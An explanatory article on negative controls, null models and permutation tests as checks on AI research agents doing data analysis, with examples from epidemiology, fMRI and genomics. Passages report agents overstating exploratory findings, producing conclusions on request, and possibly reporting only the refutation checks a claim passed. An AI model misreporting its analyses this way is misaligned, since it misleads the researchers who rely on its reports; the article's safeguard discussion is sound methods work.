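# Negative controls and null models as safeguards for AI-run data analysis

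## Negative controls, null models and AI research agents

A negative control is an experiment or analysis run under conditions where no effect should appear. If an effect appears anyway, something other than the supposed cause is producing it, which casts doubt on the main result. A null model generates data that keep chosen features of the real data but lack the pattern a researcher wants to claim. Scientists use both to catch false findings before publishing them.

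Language models now do a good deal of data analysis, so these old safeguards have a new use. A research agent is a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, reads the results and reports a conclusion, often with nobody watching the intermediate steps. Agents sometimes report patterns in data that contain none. Human analysts also make this mistake, but agents produce false findings faster and usually write them up better.

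### Chance findings and how to count them

Most statistical tests start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real effect. For a suspicious coin, the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Suppose it lands heads nine times in ten tosses. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses of a fair coin, 11 contain nine or more heads, so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05.

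A p-value describes how compatible the data are with a hypothesis. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, warns against reading it as the probability that the hypothesis is true. For example, if a coin from a shop till lands heads nine times in ten, the one-sided p-value is 0.011, but this does not mean that the coin has a 1.1% chance of being fair. It is still almost certainly fair, because crooked coins are so rare.

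At a 5% significance threshold, a test on pure noise has a one in twenty chance of a false finding. That risk is tolerable for a single test, but it grows with the number of tests. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests on data with no signal, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 64%. That chance passes 50% at 14 tests and 99% by 100 tests. For k independent tests at threshold α, it is 1 − (1 − α)^k. The worked example in *A Guideline to Univariate Statistical Analysis for LC/MS-Based Untargeted Metabolomics-Derived Data* has 3,252 chemical signals to test. If all of them were noise, about 163 would still be expected to pass the 5% threshold.

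The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, but it also misses many real effects.

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a looser target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 genes, of which 100 really respond to a drug. The test detects 80 of those and also passes 5% of the other 900, or 45 genes. So 45 of the 125 reported genes (36%) are false findings, although all 125 passed the 5% threshold.

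To keep that share down, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit: the tolerated rate, times the p-value's rank, divided by the number of tests. The analyst then finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, and reports that one and all the smaller ones. Benjamini and Hochberg tried this on a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in 421 heart-attack patients. The trial's authors had compared 15 clinical outcomes and made no correction, and nine of the 15 p-values were below 0.05. The first five were:

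| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |

Bonferroni keeps three results and the newer method keeps four, since none of the larger p-values is within its limit. The fourth is the difference in deaths, so the choice of correction determines whether the trial supports its most important claim. The 1995 proof assumes independent tests, and outcomes in the same patients may well not be independent.

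In pure noise, every finding is false, so the false share is zero if the analyst reports nothing and 100% otherwise. Keeping the false discovery rate at or below 5% therefore means keeping the chance of reporting anything at or below 5%. This makes signal-free data a clear test of a human or AI analyst, because a sound procedure should report nothing at least 19 times in 20.

Either correction requires a complete count of the tests. Wasserstein and Lazar hold that reporting only the analyses that reach a threshold makes the reported p-values "essentially uninterpretable", and they ask researchers to disclose every analysis they ran. Even a full log can understate the risk of a false finding, because it omits the analyses the analyst would have run if the data had looked different.

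### Controls and null models

PCR is a laboratory method that copies DNA until even a trace becomes detectable. A biologist who uses it to look for a virus also runs a negative control, a tube with water in place of the patient's sample. If the water gives a signal, there is contamination, and a signal from the patient's sample is only weak evidence of the virus. The biologist also runs a positive control, which has a known effect and so shows whether the method can find one. Here it is a tube of known viral DNA. If that tube gives no signal, the chemicals have failed, and the lack of a signal from the patient's sample is no evidence that the virus is absent.

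The same logic works on data. Imagine a health database in which elderly people who had a flu vaccine died less often over the winter. The vaccine may have protected them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. The analyst reruns the same code with injuries from traffic accidents as the outcome. A flu vaccine can hardly prevent those, so if vaccinated people seem protected from accidents too, the comparison reflects differences between the people. For a positive control, the analyst can plant an effect. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes doubling the incidence of an outcome that the treatment does not affect, so that the right answer becomes an effect of 2. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a handbook chapter from a network of health-data researchers, treats both negative and positive controls as research questions with a known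 answer.

A null model for the same database could shuffle the vaccination labels among the patients, keeping the number of vaccinated people and every medical record unchanged. In the shuffled data, vaccination has no systematic link to anything, so if the analysis still finds protection more often than its stated error rate allows, the procedure is at fault. Running an analysis on data from a null model is itself a negative control, which is one reason people confuse the terms. But the shuffle also removes the link between vaccination and general health, so the analysis may find no protection in the shuffled data even when healthier patients explain the entire original result. The accident comparison can detect that bias, while the shuffle detects results due to chance or an over-flexible analysis, so passing one check doesn't make the other unnecessary.

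Epidemiologists took the idea of negative controls from laboratory science. Bots and colleagues trace the reasoning to the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's criterion of specificity, roughly that a real cause should go with particular effects and not with everything. They credit Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) with making the term popular in the field. Lipsitch's group required that the treatment not cause the control outcome, and that the control outcome share the sources of bias of the outcome under study. Accidents plausibly meet both conditions. Eye colour meets the first but probably not the second, because frail and robust people have much the same eye colours, so finding no effect on it would be little evidence against bias. Schuemie and colleagues later relaxed the second condition and used many controls at once, 37 in one application and 67 in another. The spread of the estimates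 for these controls shows how large the method's errors are when the true effect is zero, and the analyst judges the estimate of interest against that spread instead of the textbook distribution.

Negative controls can mislead in either direction. The methods paper *Negative controls* points out that a control can show an effect because of a bias that does not affect the main comparison, and that two opposite biases can cancel out, so that the control shows no effect.

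*Statistical challenges in null model analysis* (Gotelli and Ulrich, 2012) describes more than 80 years of null models in ecology, including a controversy in the 1970s over whether they could show competition between species. The review also shows how much a result depends on what the null model preserves. Ecologists call a set of islands "nested" when the species on poor islands are a subset of those on richer ones, and some took nestedness as a sign that species had died out in a regular order. When a null model scatters species over islands freely, most real datasets look significantly nested. When it preserves how many islands each species occupies and how many species each island holds, only about 10% do. Real datasets easily appear nested under the first model because it treats every species as equally common and every island as equally habitable.

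Preserving more features of the data in a null model can hide a real effect. If competition has itself shaped how common each species is, a model that preserves those totals already includes some of the effect of competition, and the test will miss it. Gotelli and Ulrich accept some of that risk and lean towards the stricter models because they think observational data should be interpreted cautiously. They also want researchers to try any null model on artificial data with known amounts of structure before using it on real data, which amounts to running positive and negative controls on the test itself.

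### What a research agent does

*Fisher-R1* (2026) describes data-analysis agents as systems that write code, inspect data, run programs and revise their solutions, alternating between reasoning and the use of tools. More ambitious ones also propose the hypotheses and draft the manuscript. Agents differ in the details, but the instructions in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) and *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) suggest a typical run:

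1. The agent receives the data files, a description of the variables and a question, or just a request to find something worth reporting.
2. It states a hypothesis and searches for what researchers already know about it.
3. It writes a script, runs it and reads the output.
4. It changes something (a variable, a filter, the choice of test) and runs again, until it judges the work complete or exhausts its budget of runs.
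5. It writes up its claims, with the evidence for each and sometimes a confidence score, in a finished report.

False findings can pile up at the fourth step. An agent can try thirty versions of an analysis in an afternoon, while a person may spend weeks on them and will remember some of the failures. The basic agent in *StatefulDiscovery* has instructions to look for "patterns, anomalies, relationships, and unexpected structure" and to test hypotheses with statistical evidence. Its guidelines do not include a control run, but they do require it to save every script and its results. A record of the failed attempts may well exist, but someone who reads only the report will not see it.

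A computational biologist worked with the agent in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) on data from human genetics and from experiments that disturb individual genes and measure the response in single cells. The biologist compared the work to supervising a new graduate student, and valued how quickly the agent tested many hypotheses, even when the results were negative. But the agent often rushed into running large numbers of tests and emphasized whatever passed strict filters, when it should have presented the work as exploratory. In one round it wrongly classed all genes with names beginning in "CD" as paralogs (copies descended from one ancestral gene), which compromised the round's conclusion. Separate auditing agents exposed such failures. No significance threshold would have caught the CD mistake, because the agent made it before running any test.

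*TruthInsightBench* (2026) set agents 40 open-ended problems from ten scientific fields and attributes their weakness to judgement rather than coding. It reports that the agents "carry out analytical workflows whose conclusions they cannot adjudicate". Readers have long taken a competent, well-explained analysis as a sign that somebody competent had doubts and dealt with them. Agents produce good prose with no extra effort, so their prose is much weaker evidence that doubts were dealt with.

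### Looking first for ways a claim can fail

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, explain why agents that do well at software may do badly at science. A coding agent can run each candidate program against tests within seconds, and every failure rules something out. A data-analysis agent has no such tests. It can change how it cleans the data, which model it fits and which statistical test it uses as often as it likes, and each change tends to add another plausible explanation without ruling any out. Fa and Culjak argue that experiments, controls and replications would rule them out.

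Two AI agents analyzed the same American health survey from 2017–2018 in a demonstration of how easy it has become to produce plausible stories. Both ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier OpenAI coding model. One was told to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, the other to show no association, and both had to use defensible methods. The first agent reported that scores on a 27-point depression scale were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855).

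The demonstration is weaker than it looks. The second agent gave its estimate per 1 nmol/L. Per 10 nmol/L, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the estimates hardly conflict even though the agents' conclusions do. The prompts also dictated most of the differences between the analyses. They told the first agent to use the survey's weights and adjust for many background factors, and the second to leave out the weights and adjust for very few. The test therefore shows little about what agents do without such instructions. It does show that an agent can produce a null result on request as easily as a discovery, which is a good reason to require positive controls alongside negative ones.

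Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard for claims that rest on data analysis without a new experiment, under which every claim should come with evidence that someone tried to refute it. The agent that produced the analysis should also act as its critic, proposing other explanations and running checks that the result should fail if it comes from confounding (a hidden common cause), biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of method. Journals could require a runnable analysis package with each submission and encourage reviewers to set their own agents on its main claim. Fa and Culjak argue that scientists always knew they should seriously try to refute their results but preferred to spend the time on their next paper. If an agent can run analyses in very little time, it can also attempt refutations in very little time, so lack of time no longer justifies skipping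 them.

POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, is a precedent for this approach. It designs a sequence of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and combines the results while controlling the overall false-positive rate. In a comparison, it validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. However, it works only on existing databases and has produced false positives, so Fa and Culjak want the same effort to go into designing new experiments. They would treat an agent's output as a hypothesis until an experiment has confirmed it.

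That last demand seems right for causal claims. Their broader point, that more analysis mostly produces more stories, is probably too pessimistic, because some checks on existing data do rule things out. If an analysis finds its pattern just as readily in shuffled data, the pattern no longer supports the claim, and showing this takes no new experiment. The harder problem is that easy refutation can be abused in the same way as easy discovery. An agent can run twenty weak checks, or run twenty good ones and report only the three that its claim passed.

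Whether the proposal helps therefore depends on which checks catch false findings, and when they pass a false finding or reject a true one. It also depends on whether training can get agents to run those checks unprompted and abandon claims that fail them. Readers who see only the finished report also need a way to know that the checks were run on the analysis it describes.

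## How shuffling and permutation tests work, and when they mislead

A permutation test gets its p-value by counting instead of from a textbook formula. Suppose a gardener picks four of eight plants at random and gives them fertilizer. They grow to 14, 15, 17 and 18 centimetres, and the other four to 10, 11, 12 and 16, so the fertilized plants are 3.75 centimetres taller on average. If fertilizer does nothing, each plant would have reached the same height under either label. The gardener can therefore move the labels around and see how often a gap of 3.75 centimetres turns up by chance:

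1. Choose a statistic, a number that is large when the effect is present. Here it is the difference between the two averages.
2. Compute it with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels, leave the measurements alone, and recompute it with the same code.
4. Do this m times, and count the number of shuffles, b, that match or beat the real value.
5. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

There are 70 ways to put four "fertilized" labels on eight plants, few enough to try them all. Besides the real labeling, only two do at least as well, and each swaps the label of the 16-centimetre plant with that of the 14- or the 15-centimetre one. So b is 2, m is 69 and the p-value is 3/70, or about 0.043. If every fertilized plant had outgrown every unfertilized one, the p-value would have been 1/70, or about 0.014, which is the smallest one-sided p-value two groups of four can give, however large the effect.

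The third step has to repeat everything the analyst did while the labels were visible. If an agent picks the most striking of fifty outcomes and then shuffles the labels for that outcome alone, the p-value doesn't account for the selection.

### Why the p-value is never zero

Most datasets have too many possible labelings to try them all. Sixty patients split into two groups of thirty can be labeled in more than 10^17 ways, so the analyst draws a random sample of shuffles, often 1,000.

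The added 1 in the formula stands for the real labeling. If there is no effect, the real labeling is another random draw, equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1. It comes first with probability 1/(m + 1), so m shuffles cannot justify a smaller p-value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives a proof and an easy way to remember the formula, which is to add the unshuffled data to the list of shuffles and then take the plain proportion.

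Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, complained that genomics papers and software often used b/m instead of (b + 1)/(m + 1). The mistake is easy to make because the obvious line of code computes b/m, the share of shuffles that match or beat the real value. With b/m and 20 shuffles, a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1%, which hardly matters for a single test.

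Estimating a p-value as b/m, the fraction of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one, is a serious problem when an analysis runs thousands of tests. Phipson and Smyth imagine testing 30,000 genes, none of which responds to anything, with 1,000 shuffles for each. For about 30 of the genes, no shuffle will give a result as extreme as the real one, so the p-value will be exactly zero. Those false findings survive every correction for multiple testing, because zero is below any threshold.

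The correct formula slightly overestimates the p-value when shuffles can repeat. For two groups of five and 100 random shuffles, none of which matches the real value, it gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080. But more shuffles can't make up for too few samples. With two groups of four, even a million shuffles leave the p-value at about 1/70 or above, because about one shuffle in 70 reproduces the real labeling.

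### Thousands of tests at once

In a study of 20,000 genes, a Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold at 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. The smallest p-value that m shuffles can produce is 1/(m + 1), so a gene can pass only with at least 399,999 shuffles. If an agent runs 1,000 shuffles per gene, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, about 400 times the threshold, and no gene can pass. The agent may then report that no gene survived permutation testing. This result is not evidence about the genes, though it looks cautious. A positive control would expose the problem, because a planted effect would fail too.

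Benjamini and Hochberg's looser correction doesn't help much here, because at least 400 genes would have to tie for the smallest possible p-value before any of them could pass. Some studies are too small to reach the Bonferroni threshold with any number of shuffles. The threshold requires at least 400,000 distinct labelings, and two groups of ten have only 184,756. Two groups of eleven are large enough, with 705,432.

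A method named after the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young avoids this problem. For each shuffle, the analyst applies the same shuffled labels to all 20,000 genes, computes their statistics and keeps only the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, the analyst compares each gene's real statistic with the 1,000 maxima. The formula is the same, but b is now the number of shuffles in which the maximum equalled or exceeded the gene's real statistic. A gene passes at the 5% level if b is 49 or less.

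This controls the chance of any false finding because a false finding can occur only if the largest chance statistic exceeds the threshold. No further correction is needed, so 1,000 shuffles are enough. The method also preserves the links between genes, since each sample's 20,000 measurements stay together when its label moves. If many genes rise and fall together, there are in effect fewer independent chances of a fluke, so the maxima are lower and the threshold is lower than Bonferroni's. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) uses the permuted maximum this way for genetic variants. However, the statistics must be on a comparable scale, or a few erratic genes will supply most of the maxima and set the threshold for all the others.

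### When labels are not interchangeable

Permutation tests assume exchangeability, which means that if there is no effect, the data are equally probable after the labels are shuffled. The gardener guaranteed this by choosing plants at random, but most datasets that research agents receive don't come with that guarantee.

Laboratory batches are a common reason permutation tests mislead. Suppose a laboratory measures 20 patients and 20 controls over two days, 20 samples a day, with a machine that reads higher on the first day. By bad luck, 15 of the patients are measured that day. If only the day affects the readings, a shuffle can match the observed difference only by assigning at least 15 "patient" labels to first-day samples. About one shuffle in 500 does so, so the p-value is about 0.002 even though the disease has no effect.

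Shuffling only within each day fixes this. Every shuffle then has 15 patients on the first day and gives the same difference as the real labels, so the p-value is 1. If all 20 patients had fallen on the first day, no statistical method could separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the day. The only permitted labeling would be the real one, so the p-value would be 1 whether or not the disease had an effect.

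Repeated measurements and relatives cause a similar problem. If 20 people have five scans each and half of the people take a drug, there are 20 labels to shuffle, not 100. Shuffling the scans individually splits each person's similar scans between the two groups, which makes chance differences look smaller than they are. The analyst should keep each person's five scans together when shuffling. If everyone had one scan with the drug and one without, the analyst should swap labels only within each person, which allows 1,024 labelings for ten people.

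*Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) applies the same rule to pairs of siblings and warns that one method of removing background variables before the test mixes observations from different blocks, which makes shuffling within blocks meaningless. An agent can therefore code the restricted shuffle correctly and still lose its benefit because of an earlier cleaning step. The agent also has to know who is related to whom, which the data file may not record.

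In a time series, each value resembles the one before. Two unrelated quantities that drift slowly, such as a share price and a river level, will often correlate strongly over a year. Shuffling the days destroys the drift, so the shuffled correlations are tiny and the real one looks significant. The usual fix is to shift one series by a random number of days and move the values that run off the end back to the start, which preserves nearly all of its internal pattern. This works only if the series behaves much the same throughout. A steady upward trend creates an abrupt jump where the original end meets the original start. A year of daily data also allows only 364 shifts, many of them nearly identical.

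### Rotated brain maps and false gene categories

Brain maps have the same problem in space, because neighbouring parts of the brain tend to be alike, partly for biological reasons and partly because the software smooths the images. According to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, this similarity typically extends over tens of millimetres. A map with 400 regions therefore contains far fewer than 400 independent observations, and two smooth maps can easily match by chance.

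The "spin test" rotates a brain map instead of shuffling its values, so the map stays smooth. As *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* describes it, the analyst projects the brain's surface onto a sphere, rotates the sphere at random and gives each region the value of the nearest rotated region. The new map has much the same values and the same smoothness as the original, but the values are in the wrong places. Repeating this a thousand times shows how well two maps would match because of their smoothness alone.

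Fulcher and colleagues measured how much an unsuitable shuffle can distort results in neuroscience. Neuroscientists often compare a brain map, such as the number of connections each region has, with an atlas of gene activity. They score each gene by how closely its activity follows the map, then look for categories of genes, such as "learning", with unusually high scores. The standard null model shuffles the genes among the categories. But genes in the same category tend to be active in the same places, so if one happens to match the map, many of the others will too, whereas genes in a random set match it largely independently.

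In *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021) ran the standard gene-category enrichment analysis on 10,000 maps of random numbers, at a false discovery rate of 5%. When they also scrambled the gene data, the average category was significant for 0.002% of the maps. With the real gene data, that average rose 875-fold for the mouse brain, to 1.5%, and 582-fold for the human brain, to 1.0%. The worst categories reached 23% for the mouse and 25% for the human. Smooth random maps, which resemble real ones more closely, raised these worst rates to 37% and 36%.

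The most error-prone categories were mostly about the brain. "Regulation of synaptic plasticity" came up for 23% of the random mouse maps. A neuroscientist, or an agent that checks whether its findings make biological sense, would probably treat it as a sign that the result was sound. In a survey of published analyses, Fulcher and colleagues found that categories with higher false-positive rates were reported more often.

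They recommend randomizing the map and leaving the gene data alone. In 2010, Phipson and Smyth had similarly advised shuffling samples rather than genes, because genes are not independent. In 14 test cases, the standard null model gave significant categories for nine maps. Only one of the nine still had significant categories when random maps were used as the null, and none did with smooth random maps. For the category "aerobic respiration", the p-value rose from 0.0000005 under the standard null to 0.01 with random maps and 0.06 with smooth random maps.

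Fulcher and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the published findings are false. The randomized-map null also isn't always stricter. For the density of inhibitory cells in the mouse, it flagged 149 categories while the standard null flagged 8, because that density follows a broad gradient that most genes share. The standard null tests whether a category matches this map better than other genes do, while the randomized-map null tests whether the category matches this map better than it would match a random one. An analyst has to decide which question the claim is about before choosing what to shuffle. Whether rotation works also depends on the statistic. In simulations for *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes*, some random maps came out as related to every gene set under certain statistics, even with the rotated null.

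### Testing brain-scan software on people at rest

Null data can also test widely used software. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. In a common type of analysis, the software keeps the voxels that pass a first threshold, joins neighbouring ones into clusters and reports any cluster so large that it is unlikely to arise by chance. The formula for this size cutoff assumes that the noise is smooth in a particular way.

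Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested standard fMRI statistics on scans of resting healthy people. They made up the timing of a task that nobody had performed and drew groups of people at random, so any region that seemed to respond to the task, or to differ between two groups, was a false finding. Their published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), covers 3 million such analyses with the three main packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. Tests of single voxels kept the chance of any false finding below the intended 5%, but for tests of clusters it was higher, reaching 70% in the worst case. The main cause was that the correlation between voxels falls more slowly with distance than the formula assumes. A permutation test doesn't make this assumption, and its rate of false findings mostly stayed near 5%.

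The paper caused alarm, some of it unjustified. Two of its sentences implied that the problem affected all of the roughly 40,000 published studies. The authors corrected them. According to NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), the journal at first refused to publish the correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact. The new wording casts doubt on "a number of fMRI studies", mainly those with weakly significant results. The authors later estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting.

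The software's developers also replied. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), who maintain AFNI, objected to the emphasis on 70% in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*. They pointed out that most rates were between 20% and 40% with a lenient first threshold of 0.01, and between 5% and 15% with a strict one of 0.001, and that a 15-year-old bug in AFNI had added only a few percentage points. Flandin and Friston (2017) defended SPM in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, arguing that the cluster method fails only with a lenient threshold, as theory already predicted. These corrections of emphasis are fair, but 20% to 40% is still four to eight times the nominal 5%. Cox and colleagues themselves added a permutation option to AFNI, which brought its rates back to about 5%.

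Permutation was also unreliable for testing whether a single group responds to a task. This test has no group labels to shuffle, so the software randomly flips the sign of each person's result. This assumes that, with no effect, results are equally likely to fall above or below zero. In some of the resting data they weren't, and Cox and colleagues noted false-positive rates of up to 40% for this test.

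Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced the problem to artifacts in the scans, particularly near a large vein at the top of the head. The vein is in the same place in everyone, so its signal can look like a shared response, but it cancels out when two groups are compared. Cleaning the scans and testing in both directions brought the false positive rate down to 5% at two of the three sites. At the third, the cleaning software first had to be trained on that site's own scans. In the same study, giving each person different timings for the invented task did not lower the rates, which answered critics who had blamed the use of the same timings for everyone.

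### Testing gene-activity software on shuffled patients

DESeq2 and edgeR are the most popular programs for finding genes whose activity differs between two groups. Both were designed for experiments with two or three samples per group, and they make up for the lack of data with assumptions about how gene counts vary. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, tested both programs on large groups of people. In one dataset, with 51 samples taken before cancer immunotherapy and 58 taken during it, DESeq2 found 144 genes and edgeR found 319, but only 36 genes were on both lists.

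Li and colleagues then shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times. DESeq2 found more genes in the shuffled data than in the real data 85% of the time, and edgeR 79% of the time. Of the 319 genes edgeR found in the real data, it also found 194 in at least half of the shuffled datasets. Many of the false findings were immune genes, which researchers would hope to find in an immunotherapy study. Genes with larger apparent differences were more likely to be false positives. The cause seemed to be outliers, a few extreme counts that did not fit the programs' assumptions. Twelve other datasets also showed too many false positives.

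Li and colleagues recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for large samples. It uses only the order of the values, so an extreme count has little influence. The test did best in a second experiment, where they left some genes unshuffled as known true effects and shuffled the others one gene at a time.

Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, found a flaw in this second experiment. Some samples yield more genetic material than others, so analysts normalize the counts, or scale them to make samples comparable. If the shuffle moves a high count into a sample with little material, normalization inflates it, creating a large false difference in a gene that was supposed to have none. Li's team had also normalized the data for the rival methods but not for the Wilcoxon test. When the Wilcoxon test was run on the same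 normalized data, it did no better than the others. When Hejblum and colleagues normalized first and shuffled afterwards, the Wilcoxon test and their own program, dearseq, both kept to the promised rate on the full dataset.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) conceded in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* that the comparison had been unfair, but not that dearseq is better. They also pointed out that the first experiment was unaffected because every gene in it had been shuffled. Hejblum and colleagues share the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR, so the finding about those two methods stands. The superiority of the Wilcoxon test is less certain. The test can't adjust for background variables such as age, and at a strict threshold it finds almost nothing with fewer than eight samples per group.

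Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, tried to reduce false positives in edgeR and DESeq2 by capping each gene's highest values. Capping at the 93rd percentile cut the number of genes falsely reported in shuffled data by 99.8% for edgeR and 98.2% for DESeq2. Ge and colleagues object that capping did not eliminate the excess of false findings in simulated data that contained real effects and no outliers. They also warn against choosing the cap using the same data the analyst will test. For anyone setting up an agent, it is probably safest to shuffle the labels of whole samples in the dataset at hand, run the complete pipeline on the result, and count the genes it reports.

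### Shuffled labels and random networks

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have adopted similar controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating any such analysis on the same network with random weights, before it has learned anything. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests models of electrical brain recordings. In one comparison, trained weights scored 0.570 and random ones 0.667, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but in another the trained weights scored 19.3 percentage points higher. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the tool instead of the network. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into features that people can interpret, and versions with parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against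 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Knowing Before Answering* (August 2026) used shuffled labels. Small classifiers identified which of three states the available evidence was in from the activity of 13 language models, with an accuracy of 69% to 91%. After training on shuffled labels, their accuracy was 33.2%, which is chance. That is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass, because no classifier can predict arbitrary labels for examples it has not seen unless test data have leaked into its training. Random weights are a harder test, since they can show that a classifier would have done as well on a network that had learned nothing.

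## False motifs in genomics: choosing the background sequences

Transcription factors are proteins that turn genes up or down by binding to nearby DNA, and each one recognizes a short pattern, or motif. Biologists who have a few thousand stretches of DNA with something in common often use motif enrichment analysis to find which motifs are unusually frequent in them, since that suggests which proteins act there. This is an obvious job for a research agent, because free software does it in minutes and usually returns a long list of proteins with tiny p-values.

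A motif is "unusually frequent" only in comparison with other DNA. The null model is a second set of sequences, called the background, which the analyst chooses or, more often, leaves to the software's default setting. If the background differs from the sequences of interest in some uninteresting way, such as having fewer Gs and Cs, the software reports a list of proteins that reflects that difference.

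### From bound regions to a list of motifs

The sequences of interest, or foreground, often come from ChIP-seq. This experiment breaks up a cell's DNA, uses an antibody to pull out the pieces attached to one chosen protein, and sequences them. Places in the genome where many pieces pile up are "peaks". According to Worsley Hunt, Mathelier and colleagues (2014), in *Improving analysis of transcription factor binding sites within ChIP-Seq data*, peaks can be more than 5,000 bases wide, while motifs have 6 to 15 bases. A peak is often at least 20 times as long as the binding site inside it, so the experiment shows roughly where the protein sits and software has to look for the exact spot. The rest of the analysis goes like this:

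1. Scan every foreground sequence for each motif in a library of known ones.
2. Count the sequences that contain at least one match, or count all the matches.
3. Do the same in the background sequences.
4. Test whether the foreground has more matches than chance would produce, and correct for the number of motifs.

Binding proteins tolerate some variation in their binding sites, so the scan uses a position weight matrix, a table with a score for each of the four letters at each position of the motif. Suppose 80% of a protein's known binding sites start with G. If each letter makes up 25% of DNA in general, a G in first place scores log2(0.80/0.25), or 1.68. A letter found there in 5% of the sites scores log2(0.05/0.25), or −2.32. The software slides the table along the sequence one letter at a time, adds up the scores at each step and records a match wherever the total passes a threshold.

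Many programs also use the word "background" for the 25% in that calculation. Adjusting it does not replace a proper set of background sequences. For DNA that is 65% G and C, the adjustment would lower the score of a G in first place to 1.30 and make matches to GC-rich motifs rarer. But the software applies the same table to both sets of sequences, so a foreground with more Gs and Cs than the background will still have more matches to those motifs.

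For the last step, many tools use Fisher's exact test or a close relative. The test calculates how often shuffling the "foreground" and "background" labels among all the sequences would put at least as many matches in the foreground as the real labels do. This is a permutation test computed by formula, so it assumes the foreground and background sequences are exchangeable, which is rarely true of a real foreground and a carelessly chosen background.

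Two widely used free packages choose background sequences differently by default. Given positions in a genome, HOMER draws its background from the same genome and matches it for GC content, the share of letters that are G or C. In 2014 it was the only program Worsley Hunt and colleagues knew of that did so when testing known motifs. In the MEME Suite, STREME and SEA shuffle the user's own sequences unless the user supplies a control set. An agent that runs both packages with their defaults is testing two null hypotheses, and it may treat agreement as replication, or disagreement as noise, without accounting for the different backgrounds. Defaults also change between versions, so the agent should record the version and save the background file.

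### How GC content produces false motifs

GGGCGG is the core of the motif for SP1, a transcription factor that acts at many human genes. In random DNA with 50% G and C, each of the six letters has a probability of 0.25, so the pattern appears at any given position with probability 0.25^6, or 0.00024. At 65% G and C, each letter has a probability of 0.325, so the pattern's probability is 0.325^6, or 0.00118, which is 4.8 times as high.

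The pattern could start at 495 places in a 500-base sequence. On one strand, it occurs by chance in about 11% of the sequences with 50% GC content and about 44% of those with 65%. Most software scans both strands because proteins can bind either one, which raises the figures to 21% and 69%.

Suppose the foreground is 1,000 random sequences with 65% GC content and the background is 1,000 random sequences with 50%. On one strand, about 442 of the foreground sequences and 114 of the background sequences contain GGGCGG. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below 10^−50, although protein binding played no part in the difference. Correcting for multiple testing would not remove this false result. The p-value would be below one in a million with only 100 sequences in each set, and larger sets would make it smaller.

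The same mismatch affects every motif in the library to some degree. A pattern of ten Gs and Cs would be 1.3^10, or about 14 times, as frequent in the GC-rich set. TATAAA, which contains only As and Ts, would be 8.5 times rarer there, so the cell would also appear to avoid it. An agent could easily write a convincing paragraph claiming that GC-rich regions attract SP1 and its relatives and repel the factors that bind AT-rich DNA.

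This is common because promoters (the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins) and other accessible parts of the genome tend to have a high GC content. Worsley Hunt and colleagues also found that the GC content of ChIP-seq peaks differs between proteins in the same cells, and between cell types for the same protein, so no single background will suit every experiment.

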